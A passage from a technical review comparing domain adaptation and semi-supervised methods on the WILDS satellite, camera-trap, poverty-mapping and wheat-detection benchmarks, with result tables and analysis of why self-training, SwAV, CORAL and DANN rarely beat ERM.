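The closest test of fixed against updated labels comes from object detection in driving scenes. Hao, Forest and Fink (2024), in *Simplifying Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, trained detectors on one set of street images and adapted them to another, such as from clear weather to fog. A teacher network labels the new images and a student trains on the labels. After each step, the teacher's weights become

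θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student.

The teacher is always identical to the student when α = 0, as in FixMatch, and never changes when α = 1, so the labels are fixed. Hao and colleagues also used α = 0.9996. With that value, the original weights still make up half of the teacher after about 1,700 steps.

Constantly updated labels made performance collapse quickly. Fixed labels kept training stable and did almost as well as the slowly changing teacher, if the researchers first adapted the detector's batch normalization to the new images. The slowly changing teacher could also collapse, and stopping its training at around 4,000 steps worked best.

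This supports Sagawa and colleagues' inference, but the conditions were harsher than on FMoW. Hao and colleagues adapted their detectors without any labeled data, so if the labels a model generated became less accurate, there were no true labels to correct it. On WILDS, FixMatch trains on labeled images in every batch.

An experiment on FMoW itself points the other way. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, trained networks from random weights and measured average accuracy over two target sets:

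| Training | Average accuracy on FMoW targets |
|---|---|
| ERM | 56.50% |
| FixMatch | 56.79% |
| SwAV, then fine-tuning | 61.78% |
| SwAV, then FixMatch | 65.25% |

FixMatch added almost nothing to a network that started from random weights, but 3.5 points after SwAV pretraining. It updated its pseudo-labels in every batch in both cases, so constant updating can't be harmful in itself. The result fits the idea that early errors matter, because a better starting model makes fewer of them.

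Garg and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which each input has one kind of feature that predicts the label in both domains and another that predicts it only in the source. In satellite images, these might be the shape of a runway and the color of the land around it. Pretraining on unlabeled data from both domains gives more weight to the shape. A classifier built on those features still relies partly on color, but its pseudo-labels are accurate enough for self-training to remove that reliance. Without pretraining, the initial classifier may rely so heavily on color that self-training can't correct it.

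The unlabeled target images seem to matter at both stages. When Garg and colleagues pretrained with SwAV on source images only and then ran FixMatch, average accuracy over their eight datasets was about the same as when they used SwAV alone on images from both domains. In their tests without distribution shift, adding FixMatch to SwAV raised average accuracy by less than a point. Their FMoW scores are averages, so they don't show whether accuracy improved in Africa.

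Fixed labels can also cause problems, because a student trained on them can inherit the teacher's errors. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) describes this risk with a teacher that was trained on a tenth of ImageNet's labels and had probably overfitted to them. The paper proposes continually updating the teacher using feedback from the student. An updated teacher can therefore do better than a fixed one, if something other than its own confidence guides the updates.

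*KD-FixMatch* (2023) combines the two approaches. It first trains one network to completion and keeps only its confident pseudo-labels. A second network then trains with FixMatch, using its own label for an image when it is confident and the first network's label when it isn't. If neither is confident, the image gets no label. This gives the second network better labels early on, when its own are least reliable, though a confident error by the second network can still override a correct label from the first.

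Together, these experiments support a narrower claim than the one from 2021, namely that constantly updated labels are risky when the starting model performs poorly on the new data and little else can correct it. Both conditions plausibly hold for Africa in FMoW.

### Models built on CLIP

Recent work on FMoW often starts from CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a hospital". This works badly on FMoW. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP's ViT-B/16 version scored 18.7% in the worst region. Ordinary fine-tuning on labeled images raised this to 40.2%, above Noisy Student's 37.8%.

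Morelli and colleagues' own method, SAE-FT, reached 42.8%. It uses a second network to break CLIP's features down into recognizable concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint". Fine-tuning can change how much weight a concept gets, but is penalized for using concepts that CLIP did not originally find in the image. A simpler penalty on any large change to the features also scored 42.8%, so breaking them down into concepts added no accuracy here. The researchers do not describe using FMoW's unlabeled images.

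Chi and colleagues' method, L2C, uses only 16 unlabeled images from each new domain to adjust its predictions for that domain at test time. It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a smaller network alongside CLIP to learn what CLIP lacks. L2C scored 46.7% with ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP.

The 16 images may have contributed little to that score. FLYP, a fine-tuning method that uses no target images, scored 46.0% with the same version of CLIP and had a higher average accuracy over all regions (63.3%, against 61.4% for L2C). Model size made a bigger difference, as FLYP scored only 40.1% with the smaller ViT-B/16 in the comparison by Morelli and colleagues.

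Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, also made limited use of unlabeled test images, with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each source year. It then compares the general style of the test images with that of each year and gives more weight to the classifiers from similar years, without changing the classifiers.

LADDER raised overall accuracy from 46.7% to 50.2%, but weighting all the classifiers equally gave 49.7% without unlabeled images. In the worst region, LADDER scored 31.5% and ERM scored 30.7%, a difference smaller than its standard error. Both scores are below the 34.8% that ERM reached in 2021.

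| Result | Pretrained network | Worst-region accuracy | Unlabeled images from the test years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER (Jiang and colleagues) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 31.5 (0.7) | Test images, only to weight classifiers |
| Noisy Student (Sagawa and colleagues) | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 37.8 (0.6) | 173,208 |
| SAE-FT (Morelli and colleagues) | ViT-B/16, CLIP | 42.8 (0.5) | None described |
| L2C (Chi and colleagues) | ViT-L/14, CLIP | 46.7 (0.3) | 16 per domain |
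| Fully-labeled ERM (Sagawa and colleagues) | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 58.7 (1.4) | 173,208, with true labels |

The CLIP results show that a stronger pretrained model can help more in the worst region than the 2021 methods did with 173,208 unlabeled images. CLIP learned from web images, so a model pretrained on satellite images might do even better. But the best CLIP score in the table is still 12 points below the score of the much smaller 2021 network trained on true labels. None of these CLIP models were trained on the large unlabeled set, so it is unclear how much those images would help a model that starts with far better pseudo-labels.

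## Animal species at new camera traps (iWildCam)

Ecologists study wildlife with motion-triggered cameras called camera traps. In iWildCam, a model has to sort photographs from these cameras into 182 classes of animals. Sagawa and colleagues trained models on 129,809 labeled photographs from 243 cameras, tuned them on 14,961 from 32 other cameras, and tested them on 42,791 from another 48. The methods that use unlabeled data also used 819,120 photographs from 3,215 extra cameras. None of these photographs came from the 48 test cameras, whereas the tumor and satellite datasets had unlabeled images from the test hospital and the test years.

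Extra-domain data is harder to use than target data, but it suits how ecologists work. A newly installed camera has taken no pictures, so nobody can adapt a model to it in advance. Photographs from other cameras are plentiful. In 2021 the online repository Wildlife Insights had almost 20 million of them, many without labels. A method that could learn from such a collection would produce a single model for all new cameras, with no retraining at each site.

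### The metric and the scores

The iWildCam score is macro F1, which averages this quantity over species:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is precision and R is recall. Suppose the test set has ten photographs of ocelots, and the model labels six photographs "ocelot", four of them correctly. Precision is 67%, recall is 40%, and F1 is 50%. A species that the model never gets right counts as zero.

The table gives macro F1 in percent, with the standard deviation over replicates.

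| Method | New cameras (OOD) | Compared with ERM | Training cameras (ID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully-labeled ERM | 44.0 (2.3) | +11.8 | 54.6 (1.5) |
| ERM | 32.2 (1.2) | – | 47.0 (1.4) |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 (0.7) | −0.1 | 47.5 (0.9) |
| DANN | 31.9 (1.4) | −0.3 | 48.5 (2.8) |
| FixMatch | 31.0 (1.3) | −1.2 | 46.3 (0.5) |
| ERM without augmentation | 30.6 (1.1) | −1.6 | 46.7 (0.6) |
| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 (0.4) | −1.9 | 47.3 (0.4) |
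| SwAV | 29.0 (2.0) | −3.2 | 47.3 (1.4) |
| CORAL | 27.9 (0.4) | −4.3 | 40.5 (1.4) |

No method beat ERM. Noisy Student and DANN scored about the same as ERM, and FixMatch scored lower by a margin that could be due to chance. Even with only three replicates, Pseudo-Label and SwAV trailed ERM by more than two standard errors, and CORAL trailed it by almost six.

CORAL was also the only method that did much worse at the training cameras, so it seems to have damaged the features in general. Noise may again be one reason, because CORAL had to estimate about two million variances and covariances from at most six labeled photographs in each batch.

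### What the hidden labels added

ERM gained 11.8 points at the new cameras when it was trained with true labels for the extra photographs. So the photographs contain information that is useful there, but none of the six methods extracted it without labels.

Labels for the new images also raised the score at the training cameras by 7.6 points, whereas in the satellite data they helped mainly under the new conditions. The gap between the scores at the training cameras and the new ones only fell from 14.8 points to 10.6. Much of the gain probably came from having more examples of each species, which helps at any camera.

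The 11.8 points are a high target for a method without labels, because a person who recognizes a blurred shape as an ocelot adds knowledge that the pictures alone may not provide. Sagawa and colleagues also trained the model that used these labels for twice as long as the methods with unlabeled data, because it took longer to converge. They left photographs of species missing from the labeled data out of its training data.

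### Different cameras

Sagawa and colleagues were surprised that none of the methods worked, because several had done well in the original tests, where unlabeled data supplemented a small labeled set. They suggest that the labeled and unlabeled photographs differ more here than the data in those tests did, since every unlabeled photograph comes from a camera with no labeled photographs.

The size of the shift can't be the whole explanation, because FixMatch gained 14 points on DomainNet, where the shift is from photographs to sketches. The unlabeled images there were sketches like those in the test set, so FixMatch could adapt directly to the test style. On iWildCam, the unlabeled images came from 3,215 cameras, and what FixMatch learned from them had to work at 48 others.

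CORAL and DANN penalize differences between the labeled and unlabeled cameras as groups, but Sagawa and colleagues describe the two groups as very similar in distribution, apart from a difference in dates. The shift that matters is between individual cameras, including those in the same group. The penalty can therefore be close to zero while the features can still be used to identify which camera took a photograph, which may be why DANN scored almost the same as ERM. The theory behind these methods also offers less support here, because it bounds the error on the domains that supply the unlabeled data, and the test cameras are not among them.

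### Rare and unseen species

Self-training can reinforce a model's errors, which is especially harmful for rare species. If a model recognizes only one ocelot in five, it gives most unlabeled ocelots the label of another animal. These errors would hardly affect average accuracy, but they lower macro F1.

Photographs of unseen species, which are 13% of the unlabeled set, also add errors. Every pseudo-label on them is wrong because the model has no class for those species. Noisy Student has no confidence threshold, so it trained on all 108,452 of them, nearly as many as the 129,809 human-labeled photographs. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch skip such a photograph only if the model's confidence is below a threshold.

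How much harm this does depends on which species the model wrongly assigns. Suppose the extra cameras took 50 photographs of ocelots and 500 of a similar spotted cat that is not in the labeled data. If the model labels all 550 "ocelot", ten out of eleven ocelot labels are wrong. The 500 errors would barely matter if the model instead assigned those photographs to a species with 50,000 photographs of its own.

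Unseen species are a normal part of extra-domain data, because new places have new animals. Nobody setting up a real system could remove them without first identifying them. Sagawa and colleagues do not report results for self-training without the 108,452 photographs, a comparison that would show how much those photographs hurt performance. They are unlikely to be the only problem, because on the satellite images Noisy Student gained 3.0 points in the worst region even though most of its pseudo-labels there were probably wrong.

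SwAV uses no pseudo-labels, so its low score needs another explanation. It may have had too many clusters for the number of photographs in each training step. With about ten clusters per class, it had roughly 1,820 in total, but each step apparently used only about 96 photographs, so an even split gave each cluster about a twentieth of a photograph. On the tumor data, where SwAV did very well, about 670 patches were split among some 20 clusters.

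### When contrastive pretraining transfers

*Contrastive pretraining*, the family of methods that includes SwAV, gives similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to other images. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for a more general explanation of why this helps in a new domain even though nothing in the training makes the domains look alike.

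Their answer starts from a network of images. Two images have a strong link if random cropping, recoloring and blurring could easily produce both from the same original. The average strength of a link depends on what the two images have in common:

| Symbol | Class | Domain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | Same | Same | Two clock sketches |
| α | Same | Different | Clock sketch and clock photo |
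| β | Different | Same | Clock sketch and butterfly sketch |
| γ | Different | Different | Clock sketch and butterfly photo |

According to the theory, pretraining transfers well if α and β are both larger than γ, and ρ is larger than both α and β. This means augmentation should be more likely to blur the distinction between classes alone or domains alone than to blur both at once.

The simplest case has four images: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photo. Pretraining can learn three features that tell them apart, with these strengths:

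- clock or butterfly: ρ + α − β − γ
- sketch or photo: ρ − α + β − γ
- a mixed feature, which groups the clock sketch with the butterfly photo: ρ − α − β + γ

If there is room for only two features, pretraining keeps the strongest two. The first feature is stronger than the mixed one when α > γ, and the second is stronger when β > γ. If both conditions hold, pretraining drops the mixed feature, and a classifier trained on labeled sketches can then use only the clock-or-butterfly feature, which also works on photos.

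Suppose instead that ρ = 0.12, α = 0.02, β = 0.06 and γ = 0.05. The strengths are 0.03, 0.11 and 0.09, so pretraining drops the feature that separates clocks from butterflies. The classifier has to rely on the mixed feature, which is reversed in photos, so it gets every photo wrong.

Shen and colleagues estimated the links on real data by training a classifier to tell two groups of augmented images apart, and took more errors to mean a stronger link. Across 12 pairs of DomainNet styles, the ratios α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in how well SwAV transferred, after adjustment for each target's difficulty. In another test, they pretrained only on images whose domain was easy to recognize, which weakens the links between domains. Accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

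They also found that extra domains can help. Pretraining on all the DomainNet styles at once, instead of only the source and target, raised accuracy from 44.9% to 51.7%. But the pretraining data always included the target style, while iWildCam's unlabeled data did not include the target cameras.

### Does the account explain iWildCam?

Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, estimated the same links for two WILDS datasets:

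| Dataset | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |

Camelyon17 meets both conditions. On iWildCam, β is smaller than γ, which Qu and Xie suggest is one reason pretraining helps much less there.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the difference between β and γ is only 0.005, each figure is an average over 15 random pairs of groups, and the paper gives no margin of error. The direction of the difference is also odd, since it would mean that two species are harder to tell apart when their backgrounds differ too. This suggests that the difference is due to chance.

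The condition that iWildCam fails, β > γ, is also the less important one. In the example with four images, if β < γ but α > γ, pretraining keeps the clock-or-butterfly feature and the mixed feature. The mixed feature is misleading on photos, but it is weaker, so a classifier that separates the sketches as widely as possible still classifies the photos correctly. Transfer on DomainNet also depended far more on α/γ than on β/γ. The ratio α/γ is 1.5 on iWildCam and less than 1.1 on Camelyon17, so the formula fitted to DomainNet would rank the two datasets in the wrong order.

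For iWildCam, Qu and Xie fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet rather than on camera trap photographs. It reached a macro F1 of 31.2, compared with 30.4 for ERM, but this result doesn't test whether augmentation links one camera to another during pretraining. The 2021 SwAV run did use camera trap photographs, but only from the extra cameras, whereas the theory assumes pretraining on both source and target data. The connectivity account therefore remains a guess for iWildCam, although it has good support on DomainNet.

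### Pasting animals onto other backgrounds

Another approach uses what people already know about the shift. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) designed data augmentations for particular datasets and used no unlabeled data.

The background of a camera trap photograph can both mislead a model and help it. A model trained on photographs from few cameras may learn details unrelated to the species, such as whether a camera faces two trees or three. The habitat, however, helps identify the animal, since African elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests, and it may be necessary when the animal is blurred or half hidden. A good augmentation should therefore change the irrelevant details and keep the habitat.

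Gao and colleagues cut out each animal using outlines from an earlier dataset and pasted it onto another training background. They used only backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed that species, which roughly preserves the habitat. To test whether this restriction mattered, they also pasted animals onto any background. The table gives macro F1 with standard errors.

| Training | New cameras | Training cameras |
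|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 (0.3) | 46.5 (0.4) |
| Paste onto any background | 34.7 (0.5) | 47.1 (1.1) |
| Paste onto backgrounds from cameras that saw the species | 36.5 (0.4) | 50.2 (0.7) |

Varying the background accounted for 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained at new cameras, and matching it to the animal's habitat accounted for the other 1.8. The best of the other methods compared, which included standard augmentations, CORAL and DANN, reached 33.3.

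The same idea worked on tumor images, where the misleading feature is the stain. Gao and colleagues randomly varied the colors of the two dyes that laboratories use. Accuracy at the new hospital was 90.5%, against 75.3% for the best alternative they tested. SwAV achieved about 90.5% in 2021 with 600,030 unlabeled patches from that hospital.

### Why more cameras help more than more photographs

Gao and colleagues also analyzed a simplified linear model, which helps explain the fully labeled result. Here, D is the number of training cameras, p is the number of background features that vary between cameras, and K is the extra error of a model that ignores all those features, compared with the best possible model.

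Without augmentation, the extra error at new cameras is at least

K (1 − D/p)

on average, if D is less than p. This holds even with unlimited photographs from each camera. For example, if p were 1,000, a model trained on 243 cameras would have an extra error of at least 0.76K, and only more cameras could lower that limit. The fully-labeled run added photographs from thousands of cameras, which may be part of the reason it did so well. Standard augmentations such as flips don't change the limit, because they do nothing to vary the camera.

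When augmentation randomizes only the misleading features, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once the number of cameras, D, is large enough. Randomizing the whole background, including the habitat, leaves an extra error of exactly K, however many cameras there are.

The real results only partly fit this. Pasting animals onto any background discards the habitat, yet it raised the score by 4.5 points. Randomizing everything helped in the researchers' simulations when both examples and domains were scarce, and many iWildCam species have few photographs, which may explain the gain.

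### Combining the two approaches

Qu and Xie's method, Connect Later, first pretrains on unlabeled data with ordinary augmentation, then fine-tunes on labeled data with the targeted augmentations from Gao and colleagues. Pretraining is meant to produce good features within each domain, and the targeted augmentations are meant to connect the domains.

Their experiments cover all four combinations of the two ingredients. The table gives the score on new cameras or the new hospital, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval.

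| Training | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.4 (0.6) | 65.2 (1.1) |
| Pretraining only | 31.2 (0.6) | 91.4 (0.9) |
| Targeted augmentation only | 36.1 (0.7) | 90.5 (0.4) |
| Both (Connect Later) | 36.9 (0.7) | 94.9 (0.4) |

On iWildCam, the targeted augmentation, which relies on human knowledge of the shift, accounts for 5.7 of the 6.5 points Connect Later gained. Pretraining added 0.8 points both with and without the augmentation, and the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Connect Later scored higher than every method in the 2021 comparison except fully-labeled ERM. However, its pretraining images came from ImageNet rather than from the 819,120 unlabeled photographs in WILDS 2.0, so its score doesn't measure the value of those photographs.

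On Camelyon17, the pretraining did use the WILDS 2.0 patches. Pretraining and targeted augmentation each gained 25 or 26 points alone and 29.7 together, so most of their benefit overlaps. Presumably both teach the model to ignore the stain. Pretraining adds 4.4 points to a model that already uses the augmentation, and the augmentation adds 3.5 to one that is already pretrained. For a laboratory that would vary the stain colors anyway, 4.4 points is the relevant estimate of what the unlabeled patches contribute. The larger gains also depend on a weak baseline, because Qu and Xie's ERM used no augmentation. The augmented ERM of 2021 scored 82.0%.

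A drawback of targeted augmentation is that someone has to work out which features mislead the model and find a way to change them without changing the correct label. For iWildCam, this required outlines of the animals and knowledge of habitats. This kind of augmentation may be harder for land use, where a building's surroundings often help identify it.

### Larger pretrained models and recent scores

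Starting from a stronger model again made more difference than any of the 2021 methods for using unlabeled data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on the labeled photographs and reached a macro F1 of 43.5, or 45.5 with pasted backgrounds. The second score slightly exceeds that of fully-labeled ERM, which used a smaller network and 710,668 additional labeled photographs. Qu and Xie got similar scores of 42.8 without targeted augmentation and 44.2 with it. The same network scored only 7.8 when they trained it from random weights, so most of its performance came from CLIP's pretraining on web images.

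CLIP also did well on tumors, with 96.0% at the new hospital after ordinary fine-tuning and 97.1% with varied stain colors. General pretraining can therefore match SwAV on tissue, at least with a different model and training settings from the DINOv2 runs described earlier, which fell short.

Newer work again uses unlabeled photographs from the test cameras. Chi and colleagues reported that L2C improved macro F1 by 5.1 points over earlier work with the smaller ViT-B/16, though some of that gain probably came from its additional network rather than the unlabeled images.

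Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on iWildCam in 2026 with only 64 training cameras, so every score is far lower than in the 2021 comparison. Here LADDER has one classifier per training camera instead of one per year, and it uses unlabeled photographs to weight the classifiers separately for each test camera.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.3 (5.5) | 11.2 (1.4) |
| LADDER, all classifiers weighted equally | 44.4 (1.0) | 4.5 (0.3) |
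| LADDER | 61.7 (1.8) | 11.6 (0.7) |
| ARM-CML | 54.1 (1.0) | 14.7 (0.6) |

On satellite images, LADDER was only slightly better than equal weighting, but here the unlabeled photographs raised accuracy by 17 points. A classifier trained at one camera can recognize only the animals that live there, so accuracy depends heavily on which classifiers the model uses. LADDER's macro F1 was still no better than ERM's, which suggests that the gain was mostly on common species. ARM-CML, an older method that summarizes each camera's unlabeled photographs and uses the summary as context for its predictions, was less accurate overall but beat ERM by 3.5 points on macro F1.

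## Poverty mapping, wheat detection and molecules

In the tumor, satellite and wildlife datasets, a model sorts images into classes. In PovertyMap it predicts a number, in GlobalWheat it draws boxes, and in OGB-MolPCBA it predicts the outcomes of 128 laboratory tests on a molecule. Sagawa and colleagues had to adapt some methods to these tasks and leave out others. No method that used unlabeled data scored higher than ERM on any of the three.

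### Predicting wealth in new countries

The labels in PovertyMap come from household surveys in 23 African countries. Each label is an index of the assets people own in one place. The model predicts it from a satellite image with eight channels, seven from Landsat satellites and one showing lights at night. The benchmark splits the countries in five different ways, called *folds*. In the first fold, the model trains on 9,797 labeled images from 13 countries, and researchers tune it on five others and test it on the last five. Methods that use unlabeled data also get 55,275 unlabeled images from the test countries.

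The score for poverty mapping is the lower of two correlations between predicted and surveyed wealth, one for urban places and one for rural places. Correlation measures how well the model separates richer places from poorer ones and doesn't depend on the overall level of its predictions, so a model that overestimated every place's wealth by the same amount could still score 1.

Scoring urban and rural places separately makes the test much harder. Towns are usually richer than villages and look different from above, so a model that could only tell the two apart would do fairly well over all places but have zero correlation within each group. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) follows the WILDS recipe for ERM on one fold and reports a correlation of 0.83 over all places in ten held-out countries, compared with 0.87 for new places in the training countries. ERM scores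 only 0.49 on the stricter WILDS metric.

The table gives that metric, with the standard deviation over replicates.

| Method | New countries (OOD) | Compared with ERM | Training countries (ID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 0.50 (0.07) | +0.01 | 0.65 (0.03) |
| ERM | 0.49 (0.06) | – | 0.66 (0.04) |
| SwAV | 0.45 (0.05) | −0.04 | 0.60 (0.13) |
| Noisy Student | 0.42 (0.11) | −0.07 | 0.61 (0.07) |
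| CORAL | 0.36 (0.08) | −0.13 | 0.54 (0.10) |
| DANN | 0.33 (0.10) | −0.16 | 0.50 (0.07) |
| FixMatch | 0.30 (0.11) | −0.19 | 0.54 (0.11) |

The standard deviations are large partly because each replicate is a different fold, with different test countries. Using folds as replicates is specific to PovertyMap. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025), for example, averages its PovertyMap results over the five folds but its results on three other datasets over random seeds.

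With five replicates, CORAL, DANN and FixMatch trail ERM by about three standard errors, while SwAV and Noisy Student trail it by only a little more than one. This calculation treats the folds as independent samples, although every method ran on the same five folds. If SwAV scored about 0.04 below ERM in every fold, the evidence that it does worse would be much stronger than this calculation implies, but Sagawa and colleagues report no scores for individual folds.

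CORAL and DANN lost about as much in the training countries (0.12 and 0.16) as in the new ones (0.13 and 0.16). The penalty therefore seems to have made the features worse for predicting wealth in both groups of countries, perhaps by removing information about which country an image shows.

### Self-training on a number

Pseudo-Label was not run on PovertyMap because the task is to predict a continuous wealth index. In classification, the method treats the model's most likely class as certain, and the model learns from the difference between that label and its less certain prediction. A predicted wealth index of 0.3 would simply become a label of 0.3, leaving no difference to learn from. A continuous index also has no boundary between classes that self-training could move into a region with few examples.

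Regression also makes it hard to tell which predictions to trust. A classifier's probabilities give a rough indication, but an ordinary regression model outputs a single number, such as 0.3, whether it was trained on hundreds of similar villages or none. *Semi-Supervised Regression with Heteroscedastic Pseudo-Labels* (2025) describes the same difficulty and notes that most semi-supervised regression methods rely on consistency between predictions instead. One of them, UCVME, still produced widely varying pseudo-labels when predicting age, even for age groups with many examples.

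A possible remedy is to use a second model to estimate how accurate each pseudo-label is. Wu (2026) does this with an "instructor" model in *A Semi-supervised Molecular Learning Framework for Activity Cliff Estimation*. The target model starts with easier examples and gradually moves to harder ones. Wu reports better results than earlier pretraining and semi-supervised methods on 30 molecular datasets. Nothing in this design is specific to molecules, so it might also work for satellite images.

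FixMatch can run on regression, but without the confidence threshold that normally keeps the unlabeled loss small early in training. Sagawa and colleagues describe no substitute, so the network presumably trained on all its own predictions from the first step, when its weights were still random.

Noisy Student uses labels from a teacher that has already been trained, which may be why it scored 0.12 higher than FixMatch, although scores vary so much between folds that the gap could be due to chance. A trained teacher can still pass on poor labels. If it can't distinguish two groups of villages whose true indexes are −0.5 and 0.5, training to minimize squared error leads it to predict about 0 for both. A student trained on thousands of such labels learns to ignore any visible difference between the two groups.

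### Why SwAV's result is harder to explain

SwAV's low score has little to do with regression, because pretraining uses no wealth predictions and the later fine-tuning is ordinary supervised training. Sagawa and colleagues made this point but did not explain the result. Conditions also seemed favorable, since the network started from random weights, as it did on the tumor data, and the unlabeled images came from the test countries.

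The way SwAV alters images may not suit poverty mapping. It trains the network to give similar features to different crops of one image. If one crop shows houses and another shows only farmland, the network learns to ignore their differences, although the houses are probably a better indicator of wealth. Enlarging crops to different scales also makes the size of buildings harder to judge. The resulting clusters may reflect vegetation and terrain more than income.

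The color changes were also a compromise, because both SwAV's augmentation and the strong augmentation for the other methods changed color only in the red, green and blue channels. This can produce combinations that no satellite would record, such as greener fields with unchanged infrared readings. Augmentation did not raise ERM's score on this dataset, though it did on the three classification datasets.

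SwAV's settings are another possible cause. Each training step spread about 480 images across 1,000 clusters, or about half an image per cluster. Sagawa and colleagues also pretrained only on images from the test countries, leaving out 181,948 unlabeled images from the training countries.

Some poverty researchers use pretraining tasks that don't depend on matching altered copies of an image. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) describes a model pretrained on about 300,000 unlabeled African locations, chosen so that populous areas appear more often. The method hides 75% of each image and trains the network to reconstruct the hidden part. This doesn't require the network to treat farmland and houses as equivalent or to discard information about color and size. The method is therefore a plausible alternative to SwAV for PovertyMap, but its use elsewhere doesn't show how much it would help in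 new countries.

An older approach uses night lights as a readily available label. Researchers take a network pretrained on ImageNet, train it to predict night lights from daytime images, then use its features to predict wealth (*Poverty Mapping*, 2026). Brighter places tend to be richer, so this pretraining task is closer to predicting wealth than SwAV's is. In PovertyMap, night lights are already one of the input channels, so researchers would have to hide that channel during pretraining. Sagawa and colleagues note that the earlier studies tested their models on new places in the training countries, which is easier than testing on new countries.

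### Finding wheat heads on other continents

In GlobalWheat, a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box closely enough, and accuracy is

correct boxes / (correct boxes + false boxes + missed heads).

If a model finds 40 of the 60 wheat heads in a photograph, misses the other 20 and draws 10 incorrect boxes, its accuracy is 40 / (40 + 10 + 20), or 57%. The final score averages accuracy over the test sessions, so an Australian session with 16 photographs and 39 wheat heads counts as much as a Canadian session with 200 photographs and 5,985 wheat heads.

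| Method | New continents (OOD) | Compared with ERM | Training sessions (ID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.5 (1.7) | – | 77.8 (0.1) |
| Noisy Student | 49.3 (3.7) | −1.2 | 78.8 (0.5) |
| Pseudo-Label | 42.7 (4.8) | −7.8 | 75.2 (1.2) |

Noisy Student's score is within one standard error of ERM's, so there is no good evidence that it did worse. Pseudo-Label did worse than ERM by at least 2.6 standard errors.

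Self-training can produce incomplete labels in detection, a problem it doesn't have in classification, where it can skip an image if the model's confidence is low. A wheat photograph contains many objects, and confidence varies among them. If the model finds 40 of 60 wheat heads with high confidence and those 40 boxes become the pseudo-label, training treats the other 20 heads as background. A lower threshold would recover some of them but add false boxes. Pseudo-Label makes new labels in every batch, so a model that misses heads can learn to miss more.

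### When altering the image changes the answer

FixMatch and SwAV assume that altering an image leaves its label unchanged. If A is the alteration and h the model, a classifier should satisfy

h(A(x)) = h(x).

For a wheat photograph, however, the label includes the position of each box. Shifting the picture 50 pixels to the right moves a box with its left edge at pixel 300 and its right edge at pixel 360 to 350 and 410, so the old coordinates mark the wrong area. Cropping removes some wheat heads and cuts others in two. Masking a patch can hide a head that is still in the label.

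A detector should instead satisfy

h(A(x)) = A(h(x)),

which means that the boxes move with the picture. One could build a version of FixMatch this way: predict boxes on the original photograph, shift the photograph and the boxes together, and train the model to find the shifted boxes. Changes of color and brightness are simpler still, because they don't move anything. Sagawa and colleagues say they left augmentation out for simplicity, so FixMatch's absence from GlobalWheat reflects a choice about the experiment rather than a fundamental obstacle.

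Other researchers do use augmentation for wheat detection. *BBoxCut* (2025) proposes an augmentation meant to help detectors find partly hidden wheat heads, and tests it with three types of detector on the Global Wheat data.

Without augmentation, the student model in Noisy Student also has less to learn. It sees the same image that the teacher labeled, so it can fit the pseudo-labels by copying the teacher, including its mistakes. This may be why Noisy Student scored so close to ERM.

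### Twelve test sessions without unlabeled photographs

Only nine of the 21 test sessions supplied unlabeled photographs, three in Mexico and six in the United States. Of the other twelve, eleven were in Australia and one was in Canada.

The nine sessions contain 57% of the test photographs but account for only 43% of the score. If unlabeled data raised accuracy by 5 points in those sessions and changed nothing elsewhere, the score would rise by 2.1 points. With three replicates, the standard error of the difference between Noisy Student and ERM is 2.4 points, so the experiment could easily have missed such a gain. The paper reports only the average over all sessions, so Noisy Student might even have raised accuracy in Mexico and the United States and lowered it in Australia.

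GlobalWheat therefore only partly tests whether models can use unlabeled data to adapt to particular places. Most of the score depends on applying what the model learned from unlabeled American and Mexican wheat to fields in Australia and Canada, much as iWildCam models had to apply what they learned from other cameras. Using the whole release would not have fully solved this, because only two of the 53 extra sessions took place in Canada and none in Australia.

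Pretraining on a much larger collection of wheat photographs has brought only a small gain on this task. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FoMo4Wheat*, pretrained a network on 2.5 million wheat photographs from 30 sites in ten countries, nearly 280 times the number of unlabeled target photographs in GlobalWheat. They froze the network and trained smaller components on top of it for each task. On the ground-level Global Wheat photographs, their detectors "slightly outperformed" detectors built the same way on DINOv2, the general vision model from the tumor experiments. The advantage was clearer in outlining leaves, stems and heads pixel by pixel.

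Han and colleagues compared their network with a strong general model, so the result measures what wheat photographs add to general pretraining. The photographs might add more to the weaker ImageNet network that Sagawa and colleagues used.

Self-training has reportedly worked for wheat in other settings. The review *Domain Adaptation for Big Data in Agricultural Image Analysis* (2025) describes a method that builds a large pseudo-labeled dataset from a few labeled images and some video, then adapts the detector to new domains. The method reached a mean average precision of 0.827, which can't be compared with ERM's 50.5% because the metric and test are different. Pseudo-labels also have much more room to help when there are only a few labeled images than they do with GlobalWheat's 2,943 labeled training photographs.

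### Predicting the activity of new molecules

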